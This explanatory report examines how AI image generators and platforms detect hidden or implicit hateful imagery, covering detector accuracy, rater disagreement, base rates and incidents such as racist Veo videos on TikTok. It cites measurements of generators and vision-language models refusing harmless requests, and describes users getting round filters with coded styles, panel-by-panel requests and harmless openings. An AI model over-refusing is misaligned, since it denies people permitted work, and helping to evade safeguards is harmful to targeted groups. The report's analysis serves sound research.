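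The detectors failed for a simpler reason than with the animals. The vision-language models identified fewer than 10% of harmless digits hidden in the same way, so they had trouble detecting any hidden shape, hateful or not. CLIP, the image model that many detectors use, grouped the pictures by their visible scene, and what was hidden had little effect on the grouping. The annotators knew which messages to look for, but they still had to blur or shrink the picture to notice about a third of them.

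Blurring helps detectors as well. When Qu and colleagues blurred the pictures and then increased the contrast, GPT-4o's recall rose from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These figures cover only hateful pictures, so they don't measure how often the same treatment would cause false alarms.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) tests a detector of hidden hateful content, and its test pictures include harmless look-alikes that hide digits. The detector makes seven versions of each picture, such as a blurred one and one that emphasises outlines, and learns which versions to rely on. It compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols, and a separate component decides whether the hidden content is harmful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless pictures, was 93.2%. It correctly passed 90.6% of the pictures with hidden digits, which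 implies that it caught about 96% of the hateful ones. Simple filters without this training reached a balanced accuracy of at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A false-positive rate of more than 9% would be far too high for ordinary uploads, but every harmless picture in this test had something hidden in it. The rate could be much lower on holiday photographs, but Chen and Soydaner would need to test that. They designed the library so that an operator can add a symbol without retraining the detector, but, as with a glossary of dog whistles, someone must first learn that the symbol is hateful.

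## Disagreement over labels and the cost of false alarms

Recall and false-positive rates depend on judgments about which items are harmful, and people often disagree. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people in 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, how harmful they found 1,000 generated pictures. Agreement was low, with a chance-corrected reliability of 0.24. The researchers chose pictures because they had divided trained reviewers, so the figure describes hard cases, not generated pictures in general.

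Identity explained a little of the disagreement. Black raters gave higher harm scores than white raters about 57% of the time, and women gave higher scores than men about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. These gaps are small, but they can change the verdict when only a few people vote. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, simulated five-person South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

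However, group averages poorly predict any one person's rating. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a picture generated for the request "A person with schizophrenia". Some raters found the picture mostly not harmful and others found it completely harmful, with Latino raters and men under 28 on both sides.

Rastogi and colleagues didn't ask about political views. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) divides disagreement into a kind that clearer instructions can remove and a kind that follows the raters' party, race or gender. It treats the second kind as a real difference in values, not as error, and lists 2022 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues among its sources for it.

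People can also disagree about what a meme depicts before they consider whether it is hateful. For *IRON-Meme* (2026), three students labelled the social groups in 1,410 memes, the viewpoint towards each group and the group's role in the story. All three agreed on only 31% of the memes, and 21% had no majority. They agreed least about the roles. All three were 24 and studied social or political science, so large differences in background can't explain the disagreement.

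Members of the targeted group also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQ and female volunteers about posts with slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. When the volunteers had to assume that the author belonged to the group, alpha for whether to report a post was still only 0.18. The sample was small and came from AI research networks, but a larger one seems unlikely to produce a consensus.

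### Why some benchmarks report 95% agreement

Leng and colleagues' annotators agreed on 95.2% of the picture stories, and agreement on the cartoon animals was 96.0%. Both teams had already removed most of the doubtful material. Leng and colleagues' two screeners both recognised 217 forum posts as stories, but the team kept only the 64 that both considered hateful, so a post they disagreed on never became a test story. The annotators who labelled the pictures mostly had to decide whether a story that two people already considered hateful was still recognisable, which is much easier than deciding whether it is hateful.

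As with the cartoon animals, raw agreement is high because nearly every item has the same label. About 92% of the completed stories had the final label "hateful", so the raw agreement of 95.2% corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.7.

Detailed guidelines also raise agreement. In *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), 18 annotators, all co-authors, used written rules instead of their own sense of safety to judge whether chatbots' replies were unsafe. They agreed 97.4% of the time (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.73). This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows a policy, but the labels don't show whether people outside the team would accept the policy.

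A high score on a test set screened to remove disputed examples mainly shows that a detector can handle clear cases. If six out of ten reviewers would call a picture hateful, no detector can agree with a randomly chosen reviewer about it more than 60% of the time, and whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on which reviewer labeled it.

### A million items

Even if everybody accepted the labels, precision would still depend on how rare harmful items are. Leng and colleagues' best method for finished pictures had a recall of 80.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If p is the share of items that are harmful, its precision is

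precision = 0.802 × p / (0.802 × p + 0.003 × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a million items.

| Share harmful | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 401,000 | 99,000 | 1,500 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,020 | 1,980 | 2,970 | 73.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 20 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

About half of the test set was harmful, as in the first row. In the last row, about 37 of every 38 flagged items are harmless. Automatically blocking every flagged item would make sense only if missing a hateful item were at least 37 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

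The number of false alarms is also very uncertain. The 0.3% comes from 3 mistakes on 990 harmless sets, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 0.9%. In the last row, that range would mean between 600 and 9,000 false alarms. Another version of the method made no mistakes on the 990 sets, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. On a public service, the rate could be lower for ordinary pictures and much higher for satire.

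The flags are still useful for deciding what people should review, because reviewers would find one hateful item in every 38 they checked instead of one in 10,000. But if they wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, they would remove 150 harmless items along with at most 80 hateful ones. An error rate of that size is plausible, since reviewers disagree so often about doubtful material.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

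*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image generators refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game *Minecraft*. It tested 1,800 such requests and 1,785 harmful ones. The last two columns cover only requests about discrimination, the category closest to hateful imagery.

| Generator | Harmless, refused | Harmful, refused | Discrimination: harmless, refused | Discrimination: harmful, refused |
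|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, on the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 34.5% | 58.8% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

These rates would be lower for everyday requests, because Cheng and colleagues kept only requests that another model tended to refuse. The generators are also old now.

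Some current generators still refuse many neutral requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of them, and for 44.0% of those in the race category. GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3%. Some requests were abstract, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which may have led Nano Banana 2 to answer in text instead. But GPT Image 2's low failure rate shows that nearly all the requests could be drawn.

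Leng and colleagues tested a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana 2. It completed all but 4.5% of their hateful stories. The two tests used different requests and perhaps different settings, but together they suggest that the model's safeguards react more to the name of an ethnic group than to a hateful meaning.

Vision-language models vary even more. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding text requests to 17 open models, some of them tested with reasoning both on and off. Refusal rates ranged from 3.5% to 87.4%. A harmful picture can also make a model refuse a harmless question. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten models refused fewer than 7% of harmless questions without a picture, but up to 26% when a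 harmful picture was included. A history teacher who uploads a propaganda poster and asks an ordinary question about it could be refused for this reason.

There is much less direct evidence about satire, history teaching and art, and none of *OVERT*'s nine categories covers them. The nearest evidence on political images comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for China in simplified Chinese and 50% of those for Russia in Russian, but under 17% of those for English-speaking countries. A prompt counted as refused only if every attempt failed, so chance can't explain the gap. The prompts covered politics in general, but a filter like this would also hinder a Chinese or Russian satirist. The only example for art is in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), where GPT Image 2 refused to draw a game map for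 an escape from a mental hospital.

### Who bears the cost of each error

Some people argue for stricter filters because when a detector misses hateful material, the targeted groups have to see the abuse, and some of their members leave the platform. Others argue that strict filters silence members of the same groups when they discuss the abuse, answer it or reclaim its vocabulary, and that they silence political critics too. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar split over chatbots. Some researchers and journalists want firmer moderation of conspiracy theories and self-harm, while the free speech scholars Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama argue that AI companies' policies fall short of international human rights standards.

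The best evidence supports both complaints. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial text moderation services. All five missed a lot of implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people. The services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hate, and harmless posts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 items about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

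Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", which helps explain how both errors can affect the same people. A detector that reacts to the name will flag the group's own conversations and miss coded attacks that don't use it. Making such a detector stricter mostly adds false alarms.

Better training can reduce both false alarms and misses, at least when the context is clear. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a simple classifier had to separate 72 abusive uses of misogynistic slurs in mixed Hindi and English from 72 replies that condemned the same words. It flagged none of the replies and missed 14 of the abusive uses. But the replies contained obvious signals such as "don't say that", which satire usually lacks.

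### Moving the threshold

Many detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm and causes more false alarms. Zhang, Feng and colleagues use a standard formula to separate this choice from a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Discrimination is measured by d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.4. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.1% of harmful requests and 40.6% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 2.1. Qwen's much higher refusal rates therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing, not from better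 discrimination.

The same formula gives a rough idea of the effect of moving the detector's threshold in the million-item example. The table assumes that one item in 10,000 is harmful and that the scores follow normal curves.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful, caught | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04% | 60 | about 410 |
| 80.2% | 0.3% | 80 | 3,000 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 95 | about 25,500 |

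Going from the second row to the third catches 15 more harmful items and adds about 22,500 false alarms, or 1,500 for each extra harmful item caught. A company would need to measure the real trade-off on its own material.

The two versions of DALL-E 3 may be a real example of such a choice. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website and the developer interface use the same filters, but that the website's settings are stricter. The website refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the developer interface did, and 33 points more of the harmless ones.

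Sometimes a detector misses harm because its threshold is too high. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Google's Perspective API scored a random hateful item above a random harmless one 83% of the time, but it missed 75% of the hateful items and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught far more hate with a modest increase in false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting the threshold.

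### Responses between drawing and refusing

A false alarm does less harm when the response is milder than refusal, so a service can act on weaker evidence. The mildest response is a clarifying question. If someone requests a picture-book version of an anti-immigrant cartoon, the service could ask what it is for and offer to add a caption explaining the cartoon's history. This helps only if the model has detected what is doubtful about the request. Röttger and colleagues found that one weak model responded to 29% of their dangerous prompts with a request for clarification, often because it had not taken the picture into account. Users can also lie when they answer.

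Another option is to change the request or the output. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless requests that touched on illegal activities. DALL-E 3's refusal rate on the website fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning. Losing the original meaning would often remove the joke from satire. A visible note about the change would at least let the user object.

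A model can also do the harmless part of a task and warn about the rest. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 vision-language models to describe pictures that contained harmful written instructions. The best model responded this way only 12.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 mostly refused, while GPT-5 mostly described the picture without a warning. Ren and colleagues' ideal reply also leaves out the harmful text, which is sensible for instructions to commit a crime but unhelpful to a historian who needs a transcript of a poster.

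Doubtful cases usually go to human reviewers. While a post awaits review, platforms can hold it, put a warning on it or stop recommending it. Some send reviewers only the items that score close to the threshold, but a detector can misjudge satire and give it a score far from the threshold, so reviewers would never see those mistakes. When harm is rare, reviewers need to check everything the detector flags, which is about 3,080 items per million in the example. That is practical for a platform that can act after publication, but much less so for a generator whose users expect a picture within seconds.

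## Incidents on image generators and social platforms

Incidents on public services show that harm happens, but they can't be used to work out how often, or to calculate recall or a false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many harmful items there were. They also over-represent obvious harm, since a journalist, campaigner or parent had to recognise each case before reporting it. But they provide information that laboratory tests can't, such as how far a picture spread and what the company did about it.

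### Cartoon characters over Manhattan

In early October 2023, people used Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to draw Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and the video game character Kirby in the cockpit of a plane heading for the World Trade Center. According to Mezha.Media's *Bing users created an image of the 9/11 attack* (2023), Microsoft blocked requests containing phrases such as "Twin Towers" or "9/11". A list of blocked phrases checks only the wording of a request, so it can miss a picture that recalls the attack without any words.

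People disagreed about whether the pictures were harmful. Walia (2023), in *Controversial creation*, called them disturbing and insensitive. The reporter who covered them for the news site 404 Media said in its *Behind the Blog* that she had no problem with such memes and had made about 50 herself.

A guide on the forum 4chan included nearly the same scene of the plane and the towers, but with an Orthodox Jewish man in the cockpit. The new pilot turned a tasteless joke into the conspiracy theory that Jews carried out the attacks. 404 Media's *4chan uses Bing to flood the internet with racist images* quotes an invitation in the thread to make "propaganda for fun" and post it on other sites. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reports that 254 posts on the /pol/ board had mentioned the generator's web address since 1 October. That count indicates interest in the tool but doesn't measure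 how many racist pictures people made with it.

### Real deaths in a gentle style

In March 2025, OpenAI released a better image generator in ChatGPT and relaxed its rules on potentially offensive pictures. Users were soon sharing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. Perrigo's *How Those Studio Ghibli Memes Are a Sign of OpenAI’s Trump-Era Shift* describes some that show the September 11 attacks, Adolf Hitler and the murder of George Floyd. The Washington Post's *AI generated Ghibli images go viral as OpenAI loosens its rules* (2025) adds the assassination of John F. Kennedy and a famous photograph of an execution in Saigon.

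The trend also produced plenty of harmless pictures. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) includes an interview with a man in Germany who had turned a photograph of his cat into a Ghibli character. Reports that the trend went viral therefore don't show how common the violent pictures were.

OpenAI largely encouraged the trend, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted a Ghibli-style portrait of himself. The company slowed access to the generator, but this was because of high demand. It also refused requests to imitate the styles of individual living artists, while allowing the broader styles of studios. This rule protects artists and does not address what a picture shows.

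Unlike a racist cartoon, which would still be racist as a photograph, the Ghibli version of the burning towers shows a scene that also appears in news pictures. Any harm comes from combining a gentle style with real deaths, so a detector that ignored the style would miss it. The combination isn't always disrespectful, though. Studio Ghibli's own *Grave of the Fireflies* mourns two children who die in wartime Japan.

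### The White House cartoon

The White House's official X account joined the trend with a Ghibli-style picture of an immigration officer arresting a weeping woman. The account said she was a real person and called her a fentanyl dealer.

The picture can be read as trivialising a real person's distress by inviting the account's followers to enjoy her tears in a style they associate with childhood. The government that had arrested her also made the accusation, and she had no comparable way to answer it. The picture also matters more under the dangerous speech framework because it came from an official account, which has more influence than an anonymous joker.

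The picture could also be read as lawful political messaging. Governments often publicise arrests, and political cartoonists have long mocked people. Nobody would mistake the drawing for a photograph. In Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025), the media literacy expert Alex Mahadevan says the Trump administration's AI propaganda is "designed to push a political message" rather than to deceive viewers.

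That defence works better for the cartoon, which is obviously not a photograph, than for some of the administration's other pictures. In July 2025 the White House account posted a picture of Congressman Jimmy Gomez with his expression altered by AI to make him seem to be crying.

Both readings can be right, because a lawful message can also be cruel. A detector can't judge the image just by recognising an officer and a weeping woman, since a cartoon criticising the arrest could show the same scene. A rule against mocking anyone under arrest would also block cartoons of politicians in handcuffs. A narrower rule might protect private individuals in custody, but somebody would still have to decide whether a picture mocks them.

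### Apes on TikTok

Google released its video generator Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, then found racist TikTok videos that people seemed to have made with it. Some carried a "Veo" label, and none of the clips was longer than eight seconds, the tool's limit at the time. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* describes several that used monkeys or other apes to stand for Black people:

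| Scene | Views |
|---|---|
| Monkeys running wild in an Atlanta restaurant | over 600,000 |
| Monkeys climbing around an airliner | 835,300 |
| A monkey in a wig talking about her probation officer | 4 million |
| A monkey fleeing a crashed car after a police chase | 5.3 million |

Viewers understood these videos as racist, even though a monkey on an airliner could be an innocent joke. A comment under the airliner video said that even the AI had "black fatigue", and more than 2,000 people liked it. These reactions are useful evidence because, unlike Chu and colleagues' annotators, many TikTok viewers presumably hadn't seen a human version of the scene first. However, commenters are not typical viewers, and others may have missed the meaning.

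Laboratory tests suggest that animal characters make hateful pictures harder to detect, but such characters can't fully explain TikTok's failure. The most viewed video that Media Matters describes, with 14.2 million views, joked about the police shooting Black people and used no animals. TikTok already banned videos that dehumanise racial and ethnic groups, so a missing rule doesn't explain the failure either.

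The Root's *New AI TikTok Trend Has Gorillas Posing as Black Women* describes "Bigfoot Baddie", a related trend that shows gorillas in blonde wigs and acrylic nails.

Racist videos can also make money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that 11 accounts with TikTok Shop listings had posted racist AI videos within five months. One video, set to a well-known pop song, showed migrants' dinghies as military targets. After the journalists contacted TikTok, it removed 23 videos and said that three of the accounts had made sales through the shop. The removals don't show how many other videos TikTok had missed or already caught.

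By December, realistic fakes were spreading too. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes a video of Black women pounding on a door, captioned as an attack on a store. A false caption can supply much of the harmful message in such a video, as it did in the Indian kidnapping rumours.

### CyberWell's collection

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The posts had more than 30 million views in total. CyberWell campaigns for platforms to enforce their rules against antisemitism. It found the posts with keywords, AI tools and manual searches, and its own analysts decided which were antisemitic. The report's percentages describe this collection, which is mostly in English, and don't measure how common such posts are.

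The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI Videos Target Children With Disney-Pixar Style to Push Holocaust Denial* (2026) names the tools as OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo, Grok and the music generator Suno. About a third of the posts (33.2%) showed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, 21.5% concerned the Holocaust, and 21.2% celebrated or justified violence after particular events. A post could belong to more than one category. Some people made fake Disney-Pixar film trailers that mocked Holocaust victims or glorified Hitler.

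The table shows how many posts the platforms had removed. The post counts follow from CyberWell's percentages.

| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

The rate for X is especially uncertain. Even if its 25 posts were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

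CyberWell's own reports may also have raised the rates. The organisation warned in *The State of Online Antisemitism in 2024* (2025) that it reported posts to Meta and TikTok through a special channel for trusted partners, so an ordinary user might have less success. By 2026 it was also a trusted partner of YouTube, so this access doesn't easily explain the gap between TikTok and YouTube.

The platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence, which implies that they removed only about 52% of the rest. According to CyberWell, the posts that stayed online mostly relied on stereotypes, coded language, humour or disclaimers such as "#satire".

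This fits the laboratory evidence that detectors often miss implied hatred. But some of the posts that stayed up may have been within a platform's rules, or a moderator may have accepted them as satire. The removal rates don't show whether a detector missed a post or someone decided to leave it up.

They also do not show how quickly the platforms acted. CyberWell says that posts promoting violence often gained hundreds of thousands or millions of views before removal.

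A few creators account for much of the collection. One Instagram user, who made fake news reports, produced about 17 of the posts but attracted 18.6% of all views, roughly 5.6 million. Many other posts used one creator's song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025.

These repeated posts weaken one of CyberWell's main comparisons, that antisemitic AI content is more than twice as likely to promote violence as antisemitic content from ordinary users. Repeated copies of one violent song could account for some of that difference.

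### Altered cartoons in China

In July 2026, Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, announced that it had removed 23,400 items and penalised 1,300 accounts for altering classic children's cartoons. The accounts had used AI to add violent or vulgar scenes and labelled the results "children's animation" or "early education". 红网's *抖音：部分账号以“儿童动画”“早教启蒙”为名，利用AI技术恶意魔改经典动画* (2026) reprints the notice. One account showed a character throwing a child from a great height. Another encouraged children to like and follow it to build an audience. Douyin stopped both accounts from posting.

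The totals average 18 items per penalised account, which suggests that some people were making these videos in bulk. But Douyin didn't say how many similar videos it had missed, or how many acceptable ones it had removed by mistake. A higher total next time could mean that the problem had grown or that detection had improved.

CGTN (2025) reported that China's broadcasting regulator would begin a month-long campaign on 1 January against AI-altered videos, including disturbing versions of children's cartoons. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026) reported that platforms had removed nearly 29,000 videos by the end of March. That total also includes altered television dramas and videos about historical heroes. Many adults enjoy such remixes as comedy, according to Cao's *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (2026), so they are not all equivalent to the disturbing children's cartoons.

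New national rules on content that could harm minors took effect on 1 March. Later that month, 内蒙古新闻网 (2026), a regional news site, reported that some cartoons still had no age warning. One of them, on the video platform Bilibili, contained repeated swearing, and its 73-second version had more than 20 million plays.

In October, China's internet regulator reported 5.61 million removals in one phase of a campaign against misuse of AI. The figure covers many kinds of illegal or prohibited material, so it is not a count of cartoons alone.

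By December, WeChat and the social network Xiaohongshu had also taken measures against altered cartoons, according to *多家平台出手了！这4类内容正在“围猎”孩子，家长请对照自查* (2026) from 全国教育辟谣平台, a Chinese service that checks education rumours. Douyin announced 35,000 further removals, but for other content harmful to minors, such as videos with instructions for making dangerous toys from stationery and captions that encouraged children to copy them.

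### Complaints and harmless openings

Journalists tested a short-video platform by filing ten complaints about altered cartoons. One succeeded, but the platform only stopped recommending that video, so anyone could still find it through search. *早教“魔改”动画泛滥，“儿童标签”当对应更高审核标准* (2026), a commentary on the news site Guangming Online (光明网), argues that such a video should at least lose its "children's animation" label and disappear from related searches.

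The test is better evidence of what a successful complaint achieved than of how often complaints succeed, because it included only ten complaints. If they were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The journalists also chose the videos themselves, and the platform may have considered some of them acceptable.

Some makers also try to evade review by opening with harmless footage and putting the harmful scenes in the middle, according to 张 (2026), in *规范AI动画生产，护佑儿童健康成长*, a commentary in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. A detector that checks only the opening will miss these scenes, even if it is able to recognise them.

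Checking a few random frames isn't much better. If a three-minute cartoon contains one harmful 15-second scene, four frames chosen at random have about a 29% chance of including any part of it. Checking one frame every 15 seconds would always include part of the scene, but a single frame might not show why it is harmful, so the detector may also need the sound and the surrounding frames.

The Guangming Online comment says that the altered cartoons disappeared when the platform's minors' mode was on, but that some children found the remaining videos boring. Children can avoid this mode by browsing as guests or using a parent's account.

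### Fruit dramas and the children's label

In spring 2026, AI-generated soap operas with talking fruit spread on TikTok and Chinese platforms. Daily Dot's *AI slop videos of cheating fruit are taking over TikTok* reports that one video, about a strawberry and an aubergine with a baby, passed 26 million views. One account gained 3.1 million followers in nine days. Many plots involve affairs, racist attitudes or sexual assault, according to Open Forum's *The rotten fruit of AI slop*.

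Other videos are much more violent. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes fruit and vegetables that use guns and axes to tear their enemies apart. It suggests that these videos may get past moderation because they look innocuous. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the same violence in a less cute style. Moderators might also allow the videos because they consider violence against fruit and vegetables less disturbing than violence against people.

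Stories about affairs and revenge are generally lawful entertainment for adults. They become a concern when they have a childlike look that attracts children and recommendation systems show them to children. *警惕低俗不良内容借童趣外衣隐蔽传播* (武, 2026), a comment by a Chinese journalism student, proposes age notices for videos that combine a childlike look with adult plots, and limits on recommending them to minors.

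The Guangming Online comment instead proposes stricter review for any video that its uploader labels "children's animation" or "early education". Unofficial stories about famous characters would also need a clear notice, because a small child who sees Snow White will assume that this is her real story. *严把网络儿童动画质量关* (陈, 2026), a comment in *China Education Daily*, supports extra human review for videos with a children's label and compares it to the stricter standards for baby food.

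The label is a practical trigger for review because the platform doesn't have to guess the audience from the drawing. Reviewers would also have far fewer videos to check than if they checked everything. Makers could avoid review by dropping the label, but they would then lose parents who search for children's cartoons.

However, the proposal would miss fruit dramas that carry no such label, and it would achieve little if the platform kept recommending unlabelled cartoons to children. A rule based on a childlike look would cover more of these videos, but it would also affect serious animation for adults. An age notice would burden those works much less than removal, so a platform could add notices based on the look and send videos to human review based on the label.

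### What went wrong

Better detection would have helped in only some of these incidents. The table distinguishes between failures to recognise harmful content, decisions to allow it, and recommendations of adult content to children.

| Incident | Main problem | Could a better detector have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic Bing pictures | Generation | Yes, by checking the finished picture |
| Ghibli pictures of atrocities | A rule that allowed them, if they were harmful | Not without a different rule |
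| White House cartoon | Disagreement about whether to allow it | No |
| TikTok ape videos | Generation and detection | Yes, because TikTok's rules already banned them |
| CyberWell's posts | Detection and late removal, perhaps also the rules | Yes, for posts that broke the rules |
| Altered Chinese cartoons | Detection, complaints and distribution to children | Yes, but the other two problems would remain |
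| Fruit dramas | Distribution to children | Yes, by identifying videos that need age limits |

One advantage of stopping a harmful work at the generator is that no copies exist yet. Once the song about Tel Aviv was online, every platform had to find its own copies. But Google's checks, unlike TikTok's, can't use a caption that someone adds later, such as the reference to Atlanta on the restaurant video.

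## The rules of AI companies and platforms, applied to cases

Some of these incidents depended on what a company's rules allowed, so a better detector would have made no difference. Most written rules list harmful subjects, such as hate or sexual content, and leave it to a model or a moderator to decide whether a cheerful cartoon falls under one of them.

### OpenAI's rules and safeguards

In March 2025 OpenAI stopped treating offensiveness alone as a reason to refuse a picture. An employee's post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, describes the change as an effort to prevent real-world harm without refusing every request on a sensitive subject. Users could generate hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings, as long as the picture didn't clearly praise an extremist cause.

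This helps a history teacher who needs a picture of a Nazi rally. It is less useful against hate in an innocent style, which often contains no hateful symbol and rarely praises anything openly. OpenAI has to rely on its general ban on hateful content and the checks that enforce it to catch that kind of hate.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) includes a test of those checks. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, ran them through the generator, and had a grading model judge each picture ten times. It then counted how many of the forbidden pictures its checks would have caught. In instant mode the generator draws immediately, while in thinking mode it reasons first and can make several pictures from one request.

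| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes among all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

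The checks missed about three times as large a share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode, although the last row makes the two modes look equally safe. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn bad requests into harmless pictures, so it drew far fewer forbidden ones. Perhaps this training dealt with the obvious requests and left the subtle ones, which are also harder for the checks to catch. OpenAI doesn't describe the missed pictures, so this is a guess.

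These recall figures also depend on the grader, because any harm that both the grader and the checks miss counts as a safe outcome. That is a real possibility for compositional harm. When Leng and colleagues asked GPT Image 2, apparently the same model, for hateful stories one panel at a time, 99% of the completed stories were hateful.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the classifiers that screened requests with a language model, and trained the final monitor to reason about both the policy and the intent behind a prompt. The new version comes in two sizes, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows how often prompts designed to break the rules led to unsafe pictures that the checks failed to block.

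| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Other, including religious satire | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the rates seem to come from very few pictures. The percentages for extremism fit a test of 39 prompts, in which the fall from 2.56% to zero would be a difference of one picture. The 0.36% for hate would be one picture in about 280, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 2%. There is better evidence that the generator itself improved, since it responded to prompts for hateful pictures with a safe picture 87.7% (Sunburst) or 89.5% (Flare) of the time, up from 82.7%.

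Neither card gives a false-positive rate, although OpenAI's March 2025 card reported how often the system did not refuse legitimate requests. Readers can't tell from the new figures whether OpenAI achieved them partly by blocking more satire and history teaching.

The cards also have no rule about style. They mention satire only in a note to the 2.5 results, where OpenAI lists religious satire among the things the system should protect against. OpenAI doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the system should draw a gentle cartoon of a vicar falling asleep during his own sermon. The closest thing to a rule on combined meaning is that the 2.5 system checks a prompt and an uploaded picture together. Both cards describe a review of whole conversations, but only for biological weapons risks. A similar review for hate could catch hateful stories that users request one panel at a time.

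OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) announced that the generator can now make GIFs. A user can put a short story in one animated file, and a check that examined a single frame would miss the sequence. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for this version too, with its own safety evaluations. By then people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. If the checks wrongly blocked one harmless picture in 10,000, they would block 400,000 a week.

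### Rules at other developers

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans hate speech and harassment but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. These exceptions would presumably cover much satire, but users cannot know in advance whether theirs qualifies.

The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download, forbids uses that intend to discriminate against people because of a legally protected characteristic, or that have that effect. Because the rule covers effect as well as intent, a user can't escape it by saying that a cartoon was only a joke. But the developers can't check what people generate on their own computers, so the licence mostly matters after somebody has published the result.

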